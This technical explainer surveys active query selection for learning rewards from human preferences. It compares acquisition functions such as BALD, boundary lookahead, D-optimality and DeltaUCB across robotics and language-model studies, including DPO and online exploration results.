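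A recent robotics study, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026), shows how much the choice of acquisition function can matter, though only in simulation. The goal is to adapt assistive devices such as exoskeletons to what their users value. A control setting produces physical outcomes, such as the energy a person spends on walking, and the user's reward depends on those outcomes. The system learns from scratch, at the same time, how settings affect outcomes and how the user values those outcomes. For each query, the user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one.

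One way to choose settings is by mutual information, the quantity that BALD estimates. But the predicted outcomes may be wrong, and then the user makes a different comparison from the one the settings were meant to produce.

Park and Collins propose an alternative called boundary lookahead:

1. Assemble a target set of settings for which the user's preference is still unclear and more data could improve the predicted outcomes.
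2. For each candidate setting, predict the possible outcomes and answers.
3. Update both models as if each of these had occurred.
4. Choose the candidate that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, averaged over the whole target set.

A query therefore scores well if it teaches the system about many other comparisons, and not merely about itself. These are the numbers of queries needed to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%, with the time they would take at two minutes per query:

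| Query selection | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 |

The test set contained equal shares of pairs with small, medium and large reward gaps. On the pairs with the largest gaps, mutual information did worse than random querying, while boundary lookahead kept its advantage. Mutual information also needed more queries than random querying when the reward depended on the largest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that mutual information favours queries in regions with little data, where the candidate reward functions disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

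Failing on easy pairs is a serious fault in a reward model because a mistake about a large gap can lead to a much worse choice, while confusing two nearly equal settings hardly affects the user. An average over many close comparisons could hide such mistakes.

All 30 users in the study were simulated, and the three query counts come from interpolating average learning curves. The counts also depend heavily on the test. When it included only easy and moderately difficult pairs, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 queries. So the comparison between methods is more informative than the counts themselves.

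### Asking only what would change behaviour

Which data matter depends on what the reward will be used for. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, through a swamp, and four reward functions are equally likely. Two favour the road and two favour the bridge. In each pair, one scores the swamp at −5 and the other at −50. One query would settle whether the bridge is better than the road, and another would settle how bad the swamp is. Each provides one bit of information about the reward function, so BALD ranks them equally, but only the answer about the bridge can change the robot's route.

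Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, build this distinction into the score. They define a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand, where $w$ and $w'$ are their parameters. The best query is the one after which two reward functions drawn from the updated posterior should be most similar:

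$$a(x) = \sum_{y} \frac{\mathbb E_{w,w'}\left[P(y \mid x, w)\,P(y \mid x, w')\,f(w,w')\right]}{\mathbb E_{w}\left[P(y \mid x, w)\right]}.$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $y$, and the expectations use the posterior before the query. The system can therefore score every candidate with the same sample of reward functions, without refitting them for each possible answer.

For the robot, let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions favour the same route and 0 otherwise. Before any query, two randomly drawn reward functions agree half the time. After the answer about the bridge they always agree, so that query scores 1. The answer about the swamp doesn't change how often they agree, so that query scores 0.5.

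Ellis and colleagues tried three measures of similarity, based on predicted answers, a standard distance between reward functions, and how the reward functions rank trajectories. They tested their method on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and text from Reddit, with simulated answers throughout. Their largest reported improvement over the previous best method in learning rewards that transfer to new settings was 85%.

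An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues deals with the avoidance loop more directly. It looks for two plausible reward functions with high *regret*, the reward lost by following the wrong function, and asks the user to compare the best trajectory under each. Suppose one function scores the road at 5 and the bridge at 3, while another scores them at 5 and 8. Choosing the wrong route loses 2 under the first and 3 under the second, a total regret of 5. The system would ask about the bridge even if the robot had never crossed it. Two functions that differ only in how they score the swamp lead to the same route, so they have no regret.

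The method needs to find the best trajectory for any candidate reward, which is often as hard as training an agent. It also needs at least one plausible reward function that favours the bridge. If every member of a small ensemble undervalues the bridge, the method never generates a query about it.

Ignoring parts of the reward that are currently irrelevant can cause problems when circumstances change. If both the road and the bridge close, it matters how bad the swamp is. Ellis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring similarity on behaviour from the setting where the reward will be used. Park and Collins found something similar when they reused their learned models. With all settings available, mutual information and boundary lookahead led to about equally good final choices. When they restricted half of the control parameters in 210 different ways, boundary lookahead came closest to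 the best available choice.

### Two checks

A random test set is the simplest way to detect skewed labels. The annotator labels pairs drawn uniformly from clips saved at early, middle and late stages of training, and the reward model never trains on them. The actively chosen labels can't replace this set, because they contain too many hard pairs and the reward model has already trained on them. Labelling 100 test pairs takes five to eight minutes at the speed of the 2017 contractors, and at 80% accuracy the standard error is four percentage points. Accuracy is worth measuring separately for each stage and for easy pairs. High accuracy on late clips and low accuracy on early ones would suggest that a new agent may struggle.

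The other check is to freeze the reward model and train several new agents on it, each with a different random seed. This takes more computation but few labels. If no true reward is available, an annotator can compare clips from the new agents with clips from the original. McKinney and colleagues argue that researchers should make this kind of retraining a regular part of evaluating learned rewards. Ibarz and colleagues had already done it on Atari in 2018, but as a small part of their paper.

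New agents may visit places the original agent never did, so they can expose scores that are too high. But neither check will find the undervalued bridge, because the random test set contains no crossings and a new agent trained on the same scores will also take the road. Someone has to produce a crossing first, by demonstration or by rewarding exploration. Training an agent on the ensemble member that scores the bridge highest might also work, although Driss and colleagues found that agents with separate reward models behaved similarly.

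## Do the same failures appear with language models?

Active querying also often fails to beat random querying with language models, although some of the causes differ. The agent is now a language model, or policy, and the annotator compares two written responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula still turns scores into predicted preferences, but the reward model gives each response a single score instead of adding up scores over the steps of a clip.

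Candidates are much easier to produce with language models. A robot that never crosses the bridge supplies no clips of a crossing, but a language model can write ten responses to a prompt within seconds, and other models can add more. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so 500 prompts make 22,500. The pool can still lack the kind of response the annotator would like best, especially if all the candidates come from one model.

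The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model that has already been pretrained on a huge amount of text, so it needs fewer labels, and active querying has fewer to save. But each label can take much longer. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assumed that comparing two summaries takes five minutes, whereas comparing a pair of clips in 2017 took three to five seconds. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work.

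### Training a reward model or training the policy directly

In the loop described so far, a reward model learns from comparisons and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Language models can also learn through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

DPO treats changes in the policy's own probabilities as a reward. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The implicit reward is

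$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the policy close to the frozen copy. The gap between two implicit rewards gives a predicted preference, and training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other produces a gap of $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$, so the predicted preference rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

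This affects which comparisons are useful. At the start of training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so the gap is zero for every pair. The slope of the loss therefore has magnitude 0.5, even when one response is obviously better. A reward model that already predicts a gap of 5 for the same pair would learn almost nothing from the label.

When two responses are about equally good, a reward model may still learn something new about what the annotator values from the label. DPO, however, uses that label to push the policy towards one response, even though it is hardly better than the other. A selection method can therefore work well for reward models and badly for DPO.

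### Ensembles built from one pretrained model

Pretraining a separate language model for each member of an ensemble is very expensive, so Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained model several times instead. They gave each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuned all of its weights on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each copy, they dropped a random half of the labels and counted the other half twice. Their main model had 417 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, so the results are dated.

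Gleave and Irving compared random choice with three active methods. For each label, the system drew 16 comparisons at random from about 93,000 and chose one. The first active method used ensemble variance. The second, uncertainty sampling, takes the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. The third, Thompson sampling, picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the candidate to which that member gives the highest reward.

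After 4,096 labels, none of the three was significantly better than random choice across five random seeds. There was little room for improvement, because a model of this size agreed with the human labels on only 62% of test pairs even after training on the whole set, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gleave and Irving then tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and used it as a synthetic annotator whose true answer probabilities they knew. This let them compare an ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

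If disagreement and error were both normally distributed, the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 would be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in disagreement. With a correlation of 0.36 between the two, its expected error would be only about 0.65 standard deviations above average. Some of that error may also be on pairs that teach the model little about other pairs.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. In their view, staying close to that model reduces the number of labels needed but also removes the diversity an ensemble needs. The ensemble's overall predictions were well calibrated, so when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, that summary was preferred about 70% of the time. The ensemble could therefore estimate roughly how often it would be wrong, but could not identify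 which of its errors more labels could fix. The experiment covered only summarisation, and its pool of existing comparisons may have contained few very informative ones.

### Reward models on frozen features

One alternative is to leave the language model unchanged and use it only to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A small network or a linear function then learns to turn embeddings into rewards. Retraining it from scratch takes little compute, so a warm start is unnecessary. Formulas from classical statistics can estimate the uncertainty in the last layer without an ensemble.

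*Reviving The Classics* applies one such formula. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, as they enter the last layer, and $p_i$ for the predicted preference. The Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the answers determine the last layer's weights, is

$$\mathcal I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top.$$

The selection rule, D-optimality, picks the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant. Take two features and a pair with $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $p = 0.5$. Adding an identical pair gives a determinant of zero, because neither pair tests the second feature. Adding a pair with $\delta = (0, 1)$ and $p = 0.5$ instead gives $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. If the model's predicted probability for that second pair is 99% rather than 50%, the determinant drops to about 0.0025. The rule therefore favours pairs whose responses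 differ in ways the batch hasn't covered and are close in predicted quality.

The paper compares eight methods for choosing comparisons, including entropy, the largest predicted reward gap and BatchBALD. The reward models are small networks built on embeddings from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. The prompts come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and existing reward models supply the labels. Each round, the system draws 500 prompts, chooses 125 to 1,000 pairs and completely retrains the network. Retraining takes only a few minutes, even with 10,000 labels.

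Over five seeds, D-optimality and a version of it that also counts the information in earlier labels did better than the other methods and gave more stable results. The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't state how many labels the methods saved.

Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so the system instead scores each pair by how much the information in the whole pool depends on it. Two identical pairs get the same score, so both can enter the batch. This may be one reason small batches worked better.

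Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every method, entropy most of all. This gain may not carry over to human annotators, because a reward model can easily compare a cooking recipe with an explanation of a tax rule, but a person might find the question odd.

### Near-ties whose winner is still unclear

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimality uses labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. If the estimated reward gap is 3, plus or minus 2, the true gap is probably between 1 and 5. A label would narrow that range, but the same response is better at every value in it.

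Their practical method scores each pair by the uncertainty in the gap minus the size of the estimated gap:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on uncertainty picks A. Uncertainty sampling picks C, although the model already confidently predicts that C is nearly a tie. The new rule picks B, where the winner is unclear and the model can still learn a fair amount.

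In theory, a better query rule could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun analyse a problem with $d$ unrelated comparisons, where one has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the others have a gap of 1. To find every winner, a rule based on uncertainty alone needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that the main term in another algorithm's label requirement is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in the features, and the constant grows with the largest true gap, reaching about 19 when that gap is 5.

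The test of the practical method used human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, frozen embeddings from a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a linear reward. The method chose 50 queries at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted preferences more accurately than random choice and four active methods. D-optimality did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. This resembles the image results, where varied examples helped most at first and uncertain ones later. The accuracy results are again in charts, with no figure for how many labels the method saved.

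Misranking two responses of nearly equal quality does little harm, so a more useful test is whether the reward models can pick a good response out of eight. When two other reward models scored the choices, Zhao and Jun's method did better on average than all five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Frozen features may explain why these two papers found a benefit and Gleave and Irving didn't. With a linear reward, the uncertainty can be calculated from the labelled pairs, so it doesn't depend on how differently several copies of a network train. Zhao and Jun could also detect smaller differences with 50 runs than Gleave and Irving could with five.

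A reward model fully fine-tuned on random pairs might still be better, since it isn't limited to what the embeddings contain. Neither paper compares its method with such a model.

### Active selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests active selection in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses and training on the latest comparisons. The active method chooses queries in two stages:

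1. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses. The system averages their negative log-probabilities, which estimates the policy's entropy, and keeps the prompts with the highest values.
2. From the responses to those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly one to seven billion parameters, on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following tasks. The labels came from judges including a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a stronger one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Every combination used three random seeds.

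One measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained policy's response to that of the original. The other was the change in accuracy on standard benchmarks, which shows whether the policy lost general abilities. Active selection had the higher average win rate in only ten of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. These results show the range:

| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
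|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53% | 56% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

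The first two rows are the main exception. Random selection sometimes made Gemma-2B lose much of its general ability on the harmlessness task, while active selection did not. But each average covers only three runs. With the Beaver judge, the standard deviation under random selection was 15.9 points, which is what one would expect if one run lost about 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. If a third of all runs collapsed regardless of how queries were selected, all three active selection runs would still avoid collapse 30% of the time.

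Active selection did not prevent collapse in other cases. On the instruction task with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost about as much accuracy with either method. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy only under active selection. Active selection may therefore benefit fragile models such as Gemma-2B, but not dependably.

Win rates alone would have hidden some of these failures. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response started at 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

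Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with nine seconds for random selection. According to the paper, active selection helped little because strong pretrained models need little steering and the policy's own responses already provide varied, relevant comparisons.

The selection rule may be part of the problem. It scores prompts by entropy, which measures how varied the policy's responses are. A request for a poem can produce many different responses even if the policy has largely learned what the annotator likes. Entropy also tends to be higher for prompts with long responses, because the log-probability of a response is summed over its words.

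Choosing the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward favours comparisons the policy is already confident about, and it learns little from these unless it is confidently wrong. Before the first update, every implicit reward is zero, so the rule can't rank the pairs.

The paper is therefore good evidence against this particular rule in online DPO. It didn't test ensemble disagreement, D-optimality or separate reward models. Its largest policy had seven billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

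### Choosing responses of very different quality

Another 2026 study, *ActiveUltraFeedback* by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, found a large benefit in DPO from quality gaps between paired responses. The researchers had 30 language models respond to each prompt and chose one pair of responses per prompt for a large language model to label. They predicted response quality with an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model.

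One of their methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair of responses with the largest plausible gap in reward. Suppose the ensemble scores response A at 3 ± 0.5, B at 1 ± 2 and C at 0 ± 0.5. DeltaUCB picks A and B, because A could be as high as 3.5 and B as low as −1, a gap of 4.5, while the gap between A and C could be at most 4. InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty, picks B and C, because the probability that B beats C could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97, the widest range of the three pairs.

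Melikidze and colleagues then used the selected pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. These are the improvements over the starting model in points out of 100, with DPO averaged over four benchmarks:

| Selection | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
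| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Always the same strong and weak model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was clearly worse than choosing at random when the labels were used for DPO. With the same uncertainty estimates, it was slightly better when the labels were used for the reward model, but the 1.9-point difference was just below the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant.

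DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DeltaUCB or DRTS than with 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection. These methods reduce only the number of labels, because they still require generating 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million responses in total.

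The last row of the table makes it doubtful that uncertainty estimates contributed much to the DPO result. The method in that row always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It needs no labels and did best with DPO, so the gain from DeltaUCB and DRTS may come mostly from a reliable difference in quality between the paired responses. But the fixed pairing was poor for training reward models and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, while DeltaUCB and DRTS worked well throughout.

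Large gaps probably helped here and not in *Random Is Hard to Beat* partly because a different model predicted them. Melikidze and colleagues chose the pairs with a separate reward model, and the policy started DPO with an implicit gap of zero on all of them. A pair could therefore have a large predicted gap and still teach the policy a lot. *Random Is Hard to Beat* selected pairs using the policy's own implicit reward, which favoured what the policy had already learned. The pools also differed, since 30 models of very different sizes provide larger differences in quality than one policy does.

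The results for reward models are harder to reconcile. In *Reviving The Classics*, D-optimality did better than choosing the largest predicted gaps, whereas DeltaUCB was the best method for reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. DeltaUCB adds uncertainty to the gap, which may be enough to explain the difference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also labelled exactly one pair per prompt, so its data covered every prompt. A method that takes the largest gaps from a pool of 22,500 pairs can use many of its labels on the same few prompts.

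### Collecting preferences in rounds

Most developers have so far collected their comparisons in advance, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). The reward model then trains on a fixed dataset of responses from older policies, which repeats the problem of labels from old behaviour. The paper proposes a way of choosing responses during training and proves a limit on how much reward the policy loses while it learns. That limit doesn't show how many labels the method would save compared with random selection.

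A team at Google DeepMind has tested collection during training on a larger scale. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways:

- *Offline*: the original policy writes all the responses before training starts.
- *Periodic*: after every 400 batches of 64 labels, a new reward model and a new policy train on everything collected so far.
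- *Online*: the reward model and the policy both update after every batch of 64. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the system picks two at random for comparison.
- *Information-directed*: the system also updates online, but an ensemble of small networks estimates uncertainty in the reward and helps choose the two responses.

Asghari and colleagues say that periodic collection works better with shorter periods, but that training new models so often takes too much computation. With 200,000 labels and one pass in each round over all the data collected so far, their schedule trains the reward model on about 0.9 million examples, counting repeats. Retraining after every batch of 64 would take 313 million. Their online methods therefore continue training from the existing weights, despite the possible drawbacks of a warm start.

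Updating online also caused performance to collapse in earlier methods after a certain number of batches, and lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse. The policy trains on each pair in both orders, with a signal of $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ for the first response, where $p$ is the predicted probability that it wins. The signals for the two responses sum to zero, so training pushes the probability of one response up only as strongly as it pushes the other's down. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the collapse. If the collapses in *Random Is Hard to Beat* have a similar cause, a change like this might prevent them with much less computation than active selection.

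With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. They predict that with a million labels, their method would match offline training on a billion, but this is an extrapolation, since they had only 200,000 training prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human answers.

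Better queries can't take all the credit for the tenfold saving, because the comparison is between the complete system and offline training. The saving therefore also includes the benefits of fresh responses, frequent updates and the correction that prevents collapse. The online method with random pairs is a much closer baseline, but it uses a single linear output layer, and a fair comparison would give it the ensemble too.
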